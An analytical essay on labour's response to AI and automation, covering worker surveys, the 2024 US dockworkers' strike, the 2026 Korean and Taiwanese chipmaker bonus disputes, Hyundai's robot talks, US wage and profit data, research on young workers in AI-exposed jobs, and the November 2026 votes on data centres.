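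The formula also shows how a worker might lose from automation despite a raise, for example if AI takes over the part of her job she enjoys and leaves her to check its output. She would then have a reason to resist that had nothing to do with how much the owners gained. Money may still win over many workers. In an experiment reported in *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), the prospect of financial incentives improved workers' views of automation, while the prospect of more say in how their employer used it had no significant effect.

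### Who reacts when AI threatens an industry

Jacobs expected people who value work for more than money to react more strongly to the threat of AI. At first the survey seemed to show the opposite. In all four groups of workers (intrinsic, community-driven, status-driven and transactional), people who thought AI was more likely to replace them were less worried about its effect on their country's politics. Many of them liked AI. Among people who expected AI to replace their own job, about half of those in the first three groups thought it would be good for the number of jobs in their industry, compared with 23% of transactional workers.

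The expected pattern appeared when Jacobs instead used people's views on whether AI would harm the number and quality of jobs in their industry. For each standard deviation increase in expected harm, the belief that AI would damage national politics rose by 0.41 standard deviations among transactional workers and by 0.48 to 0.54 in the other three groups.

That difference is modest and concerns people's opinion of AI, not their willingness to resist it. The questions about jobs and politics both asked whether AI's impact would be positive or negative, so a general dislike of AI would make the answers correlate. Jacobs argues that this can't explain why the correlation was stronger in some groups than in others. Jacobs also stresses that the survey can't show causation because it was conducted at a single time.

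The sharper reaction also did not clearly extend to other political views. In a British part of the survey with about 1,500 workers, people who expected AI to harm their industry were more likely to think the economic and political system was rigged, and they tended to want more redistribution. On both questions, however, the reaction was about as strong among transactional workers as among the other three groups combined. Across the four countries, people who expected harm were no more likely to vote for right-wing or populist parties, and intrinsic workers who expected it were less likely to.

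The British data may help explain Lall's finding about redistribution. Among white-collar workers, those who thought AI was likely to replace them were more supportive of redistribution and limits on corporate power. Manual and service workers showed no such pattern. White-collar workers may therefore oppose redistribution while they expect AI to make them richer, but come to favour it if they start to expect AI to replace them.

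### From opinions to petitions

Telling a researcher that the government should do something takes no effort, so Battiston and colleagues tested whether people would go further by offering them three real petitions on Change.org. One called for policies to promote AI, another for policies to protect workers from it, and the third for both. About 43% of the sample said they would sign one, but only around 3% did.

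Some of that gap may be due to the procedure. The polling company did not allow a link to the petition when people chose it, so they had to finish the survey and then sign on another website. But the survey also put a petition in front of people, which rarely happens in ordinary life. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the American population would produce 6.8 million signatures. This is best read as an illustration of how many people 3% can be, not as a forecast. A small minority can matter a great deal if its members are in the same place and act together, as they did in the Swing riots.

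Most signers were not hostile to AI. The balanced petition received 52% of the signatures, the one to protect workers 36% and the one to promote AI 12%.

The claim in the study's title, that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people, held for only two of the three statements. The optimistic and balanced ones lowered the share of people who said they would sign by 3 to 3.5 percentage points. The pessimistic one, which is the closest to what an opponent of automation would say, made people more likely to want government intervention but had no significant effect on whether they said they would sign. The researchers could not match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so these effects concern intentions only.

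In the follow-up survey, half the respondents said they had become politically active on automation and AI or would in future. For most of them, this meant discussing the subject with family, friends and colleagues. Discussions among colleagues can lead to a strike, but a survey of people who have never met can't show when that will happen.

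## Labour disputes over automation and AI profits, 2024 to 2026

Union members lose pay when they strike, so a strike is stronger evidence of discontent than a survey answer. In two recent conflicts, workers continued their disputes after employers had agreed to large raises. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts wanted protection from automation as well as higher pay. Workers at South Korean chipmakers wanted a share of the profits from the AI boom, and when some of them got it, colleagues who had received far less began to protest.

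The Korean chipmakers' profits came from demand for AI hardware, not from replacing these workers. The chip disputes therefore show only whether people contest owners' gains while their own pay is rising. Machines did threaten jobs at the ports, and may threaten them at Hyundai's car factories.

### Wages and cranes at American ports

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents about 45,000 dockworkers from Maine to Texas. Its contract with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for shipping lines and terminal operators, expired on 30 September 2024. The union asked for a raise of $5 an hour every year for six years, which would have increased the top basic rate by 77%, from $39 to $69. It argued that shipping lines had made huge profits during the pandemic while inflation eroded wages. West Coast dockworkers, who belong to another union, already had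 a contract that would raise their pay to $60.85 an hour by 2027.

The ILA also wanted a ban on automation, including machines that still need some human help. It had called off talks in June after learning that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was checking in trucks through an automatic gate without ILA members. On the eve of the strike, USMX offered a raise of nearly 50% and proposed keeping the old contract's limits on automation. The dockworkers walked out on 1 October and went back three days later, when USMX raised its offer to 61.5%, which would bring pay to $63 an hour by the final year. The two sides gave themselves until 15 January 2025 to settle the rest, including automation.

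Talks broke down again in November over rail-mounted gantry cranes, which stack containers in the yard. These cranes make most of their movements automatically, and an operator in an office takes over for the delicate ones. Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice-president, argued that the cranes already did about 95% of their work without an operator and that the remaining 5% would soon be automated too. USMX replied that one terminal had roughly doubled both its cargo and its daily workforce after installing them.

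Both could be right, because the productivity effect at a terminal can outweigh the displacement effect. But if the extra cargo comes from a neighbouring port, dockworkers there lose work, and the union as a whole gains less than the terminal's own dockworkers do. The machines' benefits are also uncertain. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Port Infrastructure* (2024) that all ten of the country's largest container ports used some automation, with mixed effects on performance.

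Donald Trump, then president-elect, sided with the union in December, and the two parties reached a deal on 8 January. The contract still bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment once they and the union agree on staffing and job protection. According to press accounts, the contract guarantees at least one dockworker's job for each crane added. According to the union, its members will also receive the full container royalty, which employers have paid since 1960 to compensate dockworkers for work lost to containers. Nearly 99% of those who voted approved the contract in February 2025.

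A 61.5% raise was enough to end the strike but not to secure a contract. Wages were easier to settle in three days than automation, and the White House was pressing for a quick end to a strike that began five weeks before a presidential election. The early wage deal therefore doesn't show that dockworkers cared more about wages than machines. They could also worry about cranes without resenting the owners, because machines can take away their bargaining power, as in the political models.

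The American contract runs until 30 September 2030, so coastwide bargaining over the technology rules should not reopen before then. It protects jobs crane by crane but doesn't guarantee how many dockworkers the ports will employ in total. The ILA has meanwhile taken its campaign abroad, meeting dockworkers' unions from other countries in Lisbon in November 2025 to plan resistance to automation. Some Australian dockworkers have instead demanded a shorter week without loss of pay as their share of the efficiency gains, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026).

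### A share of Samsung's chip profits

AI data centres need enormous numbers of memory chips, and the boom has made the few companies that make them very profitable. *삼성·SK·마이크론, AI 호황에 커진 '성과급 셈법'* (권 and 황, 2026) reports that Samsung Electronics made an operating profit of 89.5 trillion won (about $60 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, of which its chip division earned 89.2 trillion.

Samsung's unions wanted larger bonuses and an end to the cap on them. Members voted to strike in March, and about 40,000 rallied outside the Pyeongtaek chip plant in April. On 20 May, a day before a strike that up to 48,000 people were expected to join, the company agreed to fund a special bonus with 10.5% of the chip division's results. SK Hynix, the other big Korean memory maker, had agreed in 2025 to put 10% of operating profit into bonuses. *AI 호황에 성과급 눈높이도 '쑥'…메모리 3사 모두 노사갈등* (박, 2026) reports that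 Samsung's union used SK Hynix as its standard and that Micron's Taiwanese unions later cited both companies.

At the second quarter's rate, 10.5% comes to about 9.4 trillion won a quarter. Split equally among the roughly 77,000 employees outside the device division, that would give each about 120 million won ($80,000) a quarter. Some chip workers stood to receive as much as 600 million won ($403,000).

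Bargaining power and resentment of the owners' gains could each explain why Samsung's chip workers threatened to strike in the company's best year ever. The chip division was earning about 41 billion won ($27 million) an hour, so even a short stoppage could have been very expensive. Like the Swedish workers who struck for better terms after electrification, Samsung's staff may have asked for more because they expected to get it. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the profits that might have caused resentment also made a strike more costly.

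### The gap between chip and device staff

The May agreement gave the special bonus only to the chip division. Employees who make phones, televisions and appliances received company shares worth about 6 million won, roughly a hundredth of the largest chip bonuses. 박 (2026), in *[사이드B] 삼성전자 임단협, 12월 '물밑 협의'가 관건*, reports that in January phone staff had received a regular profit bonus of 50% of salary, slightly more than the 47% paid to staff in the three main chip businesses. Those in televisions, appliances and networks got 12%.

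The union that had led the negotiations shrank from more than 76,000 members to 58,270 by 4 June, and departures sped up after the deal (김, 2026, *삼성전자 초기업노조 결국 '과반' 지위 잃어…2·3 노조는 세불리기*). It no longer represented a majority of Samsung's 128,881 employees. Many device staff joined a rival union, which had 28,569 members by mid-July, equal to about 55% of the device division's workforce (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers*). A third union set up a memorial altar at the Suwon plant to mark the day it believed management had abandoned the device division.

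Samsung defends the gap in bonuses by pointing to the two divisions' results, and the labour ministry has said that paying different bonuses by division is legal. In the second quarter, the rest of the company contributed only 0.3 trillion won of the 89.5 trillion. The device workers reply that their division's profits paid for investment in chips when the chip business was doing badly. They have a point, since the chip division lost nearly 15 trillion won in 2023. The fairness of the gap therefore depends partly on whether the divisions are compared over one quarter or ten years.

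The reaction resembles that of people in the pay experiments, who minded a colleague's larger raise even when they had received a raise themselves. But the device workers also had a practical reason to leave the union, which was dominated by chip staff. It had just negotiated a deal that did little for them, and they could expect the same next year.

In August the union for Samsung's chip workers ruled out joint bargaining for 2027, and in September it restricted membership to chip staff. Its reasons, according to 황 (2026) in *삼성전자 초기업노조 "내년 공동교섭단 없다"⋯DX에 분리교섭 제안*, were that the device workers' union had walked out of the joint bargaining team and asked a court to suspend the May agreement, and that the two divisions had kept separate budgets since 2009. The device workers' union has demanded the equivalent of 1,000 Samsung shares for each employee and a company-wide bonus pool. It has also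 protested in the neighbourhood of the chairman, Lee Jae-yong.

On 1 December, Samsung's chip workers' union, with 53,595 members, and its device workers' union, with 31,235, formally asked for talks on the 2027 contract (박, 2026, *삼성전자 양대 노조, 0시 나란히 교섭 요구…2027년 임단협 시동*). Samsung now has seven unions. Under Korean law, a union with a majority of the participating unions' members can bargain for everyone, so the chip workers' union will probably lead. Negotiations could start as early as 4 January.

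### SK Hynix's bonuses in cash and shares

SK Hynix's workers already had a fixed share of the profit, and their 2026 dispute was about whether the company would pay it in cash. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won for the year. Ten per cent of that, divided among about 35,000 employees, is roughly 700 million won each.

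A bonus of this kind can raise pay enormously while the labour share inside the company falls. Let W be ordinary pay, Π the profit before bonuses and s the fraction of profit that goes into bonuses. Then

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{W + s\,\Pi}{W + \Pi}$$

Suppose ordinary pay averages 150 million won, or 5.25 trillion for the whole workforce, and s is 10%. If profit is 50 trillion won, employees receive about 293 million won each, and 18.6% of profit and ordinary pay combined. If profit rises to 250 trillion, they receive about 864 million each but only 11.9% of the combined total. Pay almost triples, while the labour share falls by more than a third. The share can't fall below 10%, however high profits go. A union that wanted to keep the old division of income would have to ask for a much larger s, or one that rises with profits.

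The first deal, in August, offered a 6.3% pay rise and would have paid 60% of the profit bonus in company shares. The production workers' unions rejected it by 7,535 votes to 7,510. In September they accepted a second version by 8,731 to 6,566, after the company and the unions had held more than 60 meetings to explain it. 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "60여 차례 설명회 끝 타결…함께 머리 맞대고 헤쳐 나갈 것*, sets out the changes:

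- Half of the bonus is in cash and half in shares, and employees who want more shares can take them in place of cash.
- If the shares have lost value by the close of the first day on which staff can sell them, the company makes up the loss and pays the tax on that payment.
- The company pays bonuses deferred from the previous year at once, with interest at 4.5% a year.

The percentage of profit that went to workers stayed the same, so the extra 1,221 votes in favour are not evidence of how much of the profit workers think they deserve. Many wanted cash, even though shares would have made them part-owners of a booming company. Holding the company's shares further exposes employees to memory prices, on which their jobs already depend. The dispute ended without a strike, though a new union that wants bonuses in cash had signed up about 3,400 members by mid-September. The union does not yet have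 the right to bargain.

### Claims at Kakao, Micron and Hyundai

After Samsung's settlement, unions at companies with little connection to AI chips made similar demands. The unions at HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and LG Uplus wanted at least 30% of operating profit. The table shows the demands and results in the three disputes that went furthest.

| Employer | What workers asked for | Latest reported position |
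| --- | --- | --- |
| Kakao (messaging) | About 13% of operating profit as bonuses | Settled on 7 August with a 6.3% raise and a bonus of 3 million won |
| Hyundai Motor | Up to 30% of profit, and job guarantees against robots | Settled at the end of August with a raise, bonuses, shares and 500 new jobs |
| Micron in Taiwan | 15% of operating profit from the 2027 financial year, and a one-off bonus of 83 months' salary | Taichung union settled on 21 October; Taoyuan talks had ended without a deal by 6 November |

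Kakao's employees held their first strike in June, a four-hour stoppage, and later that month many took leave on the same day. Management said it had to consider shareholders and future investment, according to 정 (2026), in *두 차례 파업 끝에⋯마무리 앞둔 카카오 노사 임협 [IT돋보기]*. The settlement terms the company announced contain no fixed share of profit. Kakao had just had a record quarter, but its profits were far smaller than the chipmakers', and the workers' bonus of about $2,000 was correspondingly modest.

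Micron, an American company, told its Taiwanese staff that their bonuses for 2026 would be the largest in its history. In September it added special cash payments of up to NT$1 million, about $30,000. The unions in Taichung and Taoyuan turned this down because they wanted a permanent link to profits. The Taichung union then signed an agreement whose terms neither side made public, according to AsiaOne's *Micron, Taiwan union sign deal, withdraw from mediation* (2026). The much smaller Taoyuan union struck for one day on 22 October, and about 70% of its members opposed the company's offer, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Taoyuan Union Members Reject Profit-Sharing Proposal* (2026). In early November Bloomberg reported that Micron had suspended work on a planned Taoyuan plant. Micron said its operations in Taiwan were normal and did not comment on the construction.

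### Robots in Hyundai's factories

Hyundai plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in its factories. Hyundai's union said that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement" and asked for guarantees that its members would not lose their jobs to robots. It held strikes totalling 60 hours between 13 July and 21 August, ending with the first full-day stoppage since 2016. The lost output was 55,200 vehicles, worth more than 2.3 trillion won, according to industry estimates.

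최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*, lists pay and bonuses, the reinstatement of dismissed workers and a later retirement age as the points that divided Hyundai and its workers. Despite the headlines about robots, the dispute was mostly about issues other than automation, so the strikes can't show how much production the workers would give up to keep robots out.

Hyundai's settlement gave each worker 100,000 won more a month in basic pay, a bonus of 400% plus 12.7 million won, and 15 company shares. One estimate put the package at about 40.8 million won ($27,000) per person. The union accepted that AI-driven machines and robotics were essential to the company's competitiveness, and Hyundai agreed to keep the union informed about new projects (홍, 2026, *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*). Hyundai will also hire 200 production workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028.

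권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, describe this as a compromise in which the union accepts faster changes to the factories in return for job security. That security looks thin, because 500 jobs equal about 1.3% of the union's 39,638 members, and the reported terms don't give the union a veto over robots or guarantee a minimum workforce size. The American dockworkers got more, with a ban on full automation and a say over staffing before semi-automated machines arrive. About 62% of Hyundai workers who voted approved the deal, but they were voting on a package of pay, bonuses and hiring, so the result doesn't show whether they were content with the clause on robots.

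### Who is entitled to a windfall

Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, opposes tying bonuses directly to operating profit. He argues that a company belongs to its shareholders, who bear the risk, and that nobody had asked them about the bonus deals. Nam (2026), in *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*, reports that the government was considering a law requiring shareholder approval for such schemes. President Lee Jae Myung went further in July, saying that disputes over a fixed share of profit should not count as labour disputes. If the law followed that view, workers presumably could not legally strike over a share of profit. A shareholder group filed police complaints against the heads of Samsung and SK Hynix for agreeing to the bonuses.

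The economic argument against the bonus agreements is that workers share the gains but not the losses. Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays, compares the agreements to "a free option". Korean law makes it difficult to dismiss employees, so their jobs are protected when profits fall, and they receive bonuses when profits rise. Shareholders funded chip plants in years when the plants lost money, and they may invest less if they expect to give up a tenth of the profits in every boom.

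SK Hynix's second deal partly answers this objection, because employees agreed to let the company postpone some of their wages in loss-making years. The company still owes those wages, however, so shareholders continue to bear most of the risk. Profit-linked bonuses also have an advantage for employers because, unlike ordinary raises, they shrink automatically when the boom ends.

The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions replied to the president that bargaining over how to share the fruits of labour is among a union's most basic tasks. Workers also complain that bonuses usually go to senior managers while ordinary staff face uncertainty from AI and restructuring. Neither side's principle determines how large the workers' share should be. The chip windfall depended on employees' skill, shareholders' past investment and a surge in demand that neither group had created, so there is no obvious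 way to work out how much each contributed.

Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that owns SK Hynix, has said that the company may need to revise its bonuses if they harm shareholders, suppliers or the wider industry. Suppliers' workers helped to make the chips but do not share in the bonuses. A bonus deal can narrow the gap between owners and one group of employees while widening the gap between those employees and everyone else. Business groups also say that a recent change in the law has given unions too much power and encouraged them to threaten strikes.

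### Disputes that do not make the news

A list of strikes can miss much of the bargaining over automation and AI profits. At Kia, Hyundai's sister company, the union had also asked for guarantees against Atlas, and talks broke down at one stage. But Kia reached a tentative agreement on the same day as Hyundai, with the same rise in basic pay and a separate accord on job security, and it was on course for a sixth year without a strike. Several of Kakao's affiliates also settled but drew far less attention than the parent company. At Micron, the Taoyuan strike made headlines, although the Taichung union that settled the day before was several times larger.

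These cases show that a large raise does not always end a conflict, and that people sometimes protest when colleagues gain more than they do. They don't show how often either happens. To find out, a researcher would need to list every company whose profits had jumped or that had announced plans to automate, and count how many had disputes. Comparing them with similar companies whose profits had not changed would also help. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the wave of disputes in Korea came from AI profits and how much from the new labour law or a long tradition of militant unions.

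Ballots are better evidence of members' views than rallies because they include members who would never march. At SK Hynix, turnout was above 93%, and about half of the voters were willing to accept the first offer. But ballots include only employed union members. If Hyundai uses a robot in 2030 instead of hiring a young worker, that person won't be able to vote on the contract or join a strike.

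## Jobs, pay and public opinion in the United States during the AI boom

In the United States, firms have been hiring fewer young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work. In November 2026, voters sided against data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, in 40 of 41 local contests. The two may be connected, since people who are not hired can still vote. But voters may also have been reacting to prices, which had been rising faster than pay since the spring, or to the large amounts of electricity and water that data centres use. There is also little sign that established workers have lost their jobs to AI.

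### Pay, profits and jobs in 2026

American hourly pay is still rising in dollars, but by autumn 2026 it bought slightly less than a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026) puts average hourly pay at private employers at $37.86 in September, up 3.2% from a year before, while consumer prices rose 3.7%. Real hourly pay therefore fell 0.5%, and it didn't change in October. The average working week lengthened by 0.6%, so real weekly pay stayed the same.

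The decline in real pay is recent. Monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show that real hourly pay grew by 1.2% in the year to February 2026. Prices then jumped, largely because of oil, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. An hour's pay still bought about 0.3% more in September 2026 than in September 2024.

Median pay kept ahead of inflation for longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the median full-time worker earned 4.6% more in the second quarter than a year earlier, while prices rose 3.9%. The bureau's *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) put the median at $1,232 a week in the third quarter, up only 1.5%, while prices rose 3.5%. The table shows the changes adjusted for inflation, calculated from these and earlier bureau releases.

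| Change from a year earlier, after inflation | Average hourly pay | Median weekly pay, full-time workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2026 | +0.9% | +0.7% |
| Second quarter | −0.4% | +0.7% |
| Third quarter | −0.3% | −1.9% |

In the second quarter the median rose while the average fell, the opposite of what we would expect if only the best-paid were gaining. But the two columns cover different people, and the median comes from a household survey whose results can jump from one quarter to the next. The 1.9% drop is probably partly noise.

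It is hard to use 2026 to study backlash amid rising wages, because voters who felt poorer may have been right. Real pay was growing in the winter, but by the time people voted in November it had been flat or falling for about half a year.

Owners did much better. Corporate profits rose by $206 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, after an even larger rise in the second. In *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) calculates that after-tax profits reached a record 12.2% of GDP, up from 10.7% at the end of 2024. He puts the difference at about $3,300 a year for every American household.

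The news about jobs is harder to interpret. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and that revisions took 78,000 off the totals for September and October. Yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The jobs figure comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a separate survey of households. The employer survey has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, so the reported loss could easily have been a small gain. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) says economists found the report confusing. If hiring really is slowing, CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)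 suggests that high interest rates and inflation are the reason.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

If AI has affected jobs yet, the effect should be easiest to see among beginners, whose work often consists of routine tasks that someone else checks. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up.

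Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, this shortfall was 15%.

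Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job losses. Most of the shortfall among young workers arose because firms hired fewer of them, not because more left or lost their jobs. The shortfall is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, according to a classification of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

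AI has hardly affected base pay, so people already working in exposed jobs have generally not taken a pay cut. Hiring fewer low-paid beginners may even raise average pay slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for each occupation's education requirements. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, and the gap is wider in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

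Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. They use a double comparison:

$$R = \left(\ln Y_{\text{exposed}} - \ln Y_{\text{other}}\right) - \left(\ln O_{\text{exposed}} - \ln O_{\text{other}}\right)$$

Y is the number of young workers and O is the number of older ones. The first bracket shows how young people in exposed jobs fared relative to young people elsewhere. Subtracting the second bracket removes much of the effect of anything that affected workers of every age in exposed jobs, such as a slump in the software industry.

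In employer records from 21 states, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by about 13% in exposed industries between 2022 and the end of 2025 and rose by about 9% in others. Among people aged 35 to 44, it rose by about 2% in exposed industries and 7% in others. Together these changes amount to a relative decline of about 16% for young people in exposed industries.

The same calculation gives about 15% for the period around the 2001 recession and 18% for the one around the 2008–09 recession. Young workers in these industries have therefore had equally large losses that AI did not cause. But in those years older workers in the same industries lost jobs too, which has not happened this time. The recent decline is also unusually large for a period without a downturn, so it needs an explanation, though that could be interest rates or firms correcting for too much hiring after the pandemic.

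The household survey results are less certain. Meng and Chen first find a relative decline of about 12%. When they weight every combination of occupation and state equally, regardless of size, the estimate falls to 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other researchers disagree about whether AI has reduced employment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites an earlier paper by Bharat Chandar alone, which found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations in the household survey. It also cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that exposed sectors gained jobs and total pay on average but lost jobs where AI replaces people more directly. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who could identify which firms had adopted AI, found that those firms slowed their hiring of junior staff. Humlum and Vestergaard studied adoption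 in Denmark and found no such decline for early-career workers. In the United States, Ozimek and Goldschlag found that employment weakened among young adults both with and without degrees. That counts somewhat against AI as the main cause, because language models threaten office work more than most jobs open to people without a degree.

An applicant who gets no reply can't tell whether the firm used AI instead, hired someone older or never meant to hire anyone, so she has no clear target for protest.

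### Why AI came too late to explain most of the fall

The American labour share has been falling since about 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the latest record low also mostly predate AI. According to Roytburg, he attributes them to a decade of older automation, investment, and cautious hiring by firms that had taken on too many people at the end of the pandemic.

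Profits are a rough guide to the timing. By Baker's figures, after-tax profits were 5.8% of GDP in 2000, and about three-quarters of the rise from then to the 2026 record came before 2025. For most of those years, generative AI products did not exist.

The profit share rose by about 0.2 points a year until the end of 2024 and has risen by more than 0.8 points a year since then. AI may explain part of the faster rise. Between 2019 and mid-2026, profits grew by 303% in computers and electronics, but they also grew by 292% in chemicals (mainly drugs) and 590% in fossil fuels, industries with little connection to AI. GDP grew by 53.5% over the same period, before adjusting for inflation. Congress also cut corporate taxes in 2017 and 2025, which raises after-tax profits even if wages don't change.

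AI can lower the labour share without replacing workers if the firms that sell chips and computing power earn exceptional profits, as they have in South Korea. Daco says that so far AI has mainly concentrated gains in fewer firms. He compares this with the 1990s, when a few companies initially took most of the gains from information technology and wages rose later, once cheap software had spread. AI may not follow the same timetable, and Daco doubts that the labour share will stop falling at 50%.

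The payroll data support the view that displacement by AI explains little of the decline in labour's share so far. People aged 22 to 25 earn a small part of the national wage bill, and most of them don't work in the most exposed occupations. If AI had cut labour's share mainly by replacing workers, employment or pay should have fallen among experienced people in exposed jobs, who earn most of the wages in those jobs. But the data end in June 2026, and AI has continued to improve since then.

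### Worried about AI, but voting on something else

In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 64% of 5,410 US adults surveyed in August 2024 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Asked about themselves, 43% expected AI to harm them and 24% expected it to benefit them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a year after that survey, 71% of 4,446 adults were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

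Hardly anybody mentions AI unless pollsters bring it up, as they do in these questions. In April 2026, Fox News asked Americans to name the country's most important issue in their own words. At most 1% named AI, because only 1% gave answers that the pollsters filed under "other", the only category that could have included it. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, cites this poll and a January survey by the polling firm Blue Rose. In that survey, AI was not among voters' twenty most important issues, although it was rising in importance faster than any other issue.

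When a survey question allows only one answer, a worry about AI can be counted under another category. Someone who fears that her son won't find work as a programmer because of AI may answer "jobs" or "the economy". The Fox News result shows that few people put AI first, but it doesn't rule out that many people's votes could depend on it.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* distinguishes anxiety from backlash, which it says includes concrete demands for punitive policies, and argues that there was no backlash yet. State legislators had proposed many AI bills, but the ones about work were modest, mostly limiting how employers could use AI to monitor staff or decide whom to hire or fire. No state or federal bill dealt with mass displacement. The essay predicts a backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people have a clear story that blames AI.

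That would take unemployment from November's rate to 6%, about the level that economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected in 2030 if AI advances rapidly. The essay calls its threshold arbitrary, and the threshold is based on how voters punished governments when jobs and output fell together. In a boom, voters might be more forgiving because the government has money to spend, or less forgiving because they can see other people getting rich.

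### The votes of November 2026

Six months after that essay, voters did make concrete demands. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that on 3 November they approved 27 local measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped get them built. Only in Harwood, North Dakota, did voters reject a tighter rule, which would have required reviews of data centres and other developments.

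The 41 contests are not a random sample of American towns. Data centres usually get onto the ballot where people are already fighting over them, and Ohio had more of these contests than any other state. The 13 defeats for the builders' side are harder to dismiss, because whoever proposed those measures presumably expected to win, unless opponents had forced the vote.

Data centres were also an issue in larger races. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa unexpectedly beat the governor, Greg Abbott, after promising to keep a moratorium on building them until the state passed a law on their effects. Texas accounts for 41% of the new American data-centre capacity due in 2028, according to *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026). Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes this partly to anger over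 data centres.

The "earthquake" in Curi's title comes from Brad Carson, who co-founded a group that campaigns for rules on AI and so had reason to see the result that way. Politics Home published the opposite view under the headline *Talk of a midterm 'techlash' is overblown* (2026). Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI was the least common reason voters gave for their choice, at 1%. Mills does not give Buchanan's sample size or question wording, but the figure matches the Fox News poll.

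The 1% and the 40 out of 41 are compatible, because a voter can choose a candidate for Congress based on grocery prices and vote against a data centre on the same ballot. Her vote on the local measure shows which side she is on but not how much she cares. When Buchanan asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, his respondents named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies.

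### What the voters may have been against

Electricity bills and water are the most obvious reasons to vote against a data centre. Hinojosa wanted the Texas law to deal with water, electricity, air and property rights, none of which concerns wages. The writer Matthew Yglesias has argued that much of the opposition is the usual resistance to nearby construction. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, says Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning places that passed restrictions voted in much the same way, which fits a local dispute better than a partisan one. He warns against treating worries about bills and water as irrational, but also thinks wider fears about AI affected how people saw data centres.

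If electricity bills and water use fully explained the opposition, people would object just as much to any other plant that used as much power or water. They would also object less when a company paid for its own power supply. Neither Persily's observation nor the election results can show whether people react this way.

Distrust of technology firms would explain some concerns that utility bills don't. People in Buchanan's focus groups wondered whether data centres would expand surveillance. When he told them that the buildings keep services such as GPS and Netflix running, some replied that those already worked fine. Technology executives have also warned for years that their own products may destroy jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard less anger about any particular use of AI than a feeling that the world was changing too fast and that people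 were losing control of it.

Anger over distribution is the explanation most closely related to the puzzle of rising pay and a falling labour share, and there is some evidence for it. Mamo heard voters ask who would benefit from the changing economy. Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as places where "nobody actually works". That complaint could reflect anger that the income goes to capital rather than workers, but people also say this about any large facility nearby that brings noise and few jobs.

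California voted more directly on owners' wealth through Proposition 40, which would have imposed a 5% tax on the assets of people worth more than a billion dollars. Curi reports that it was heading for defeat in the early count, in a heavily Democratic state where many AI fortunes are held. Opponents were well funded and included the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom. Some voters may have liked the principle but feared that billionaires would leave. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters in 2026 were mainly angry at the people who own the machines.

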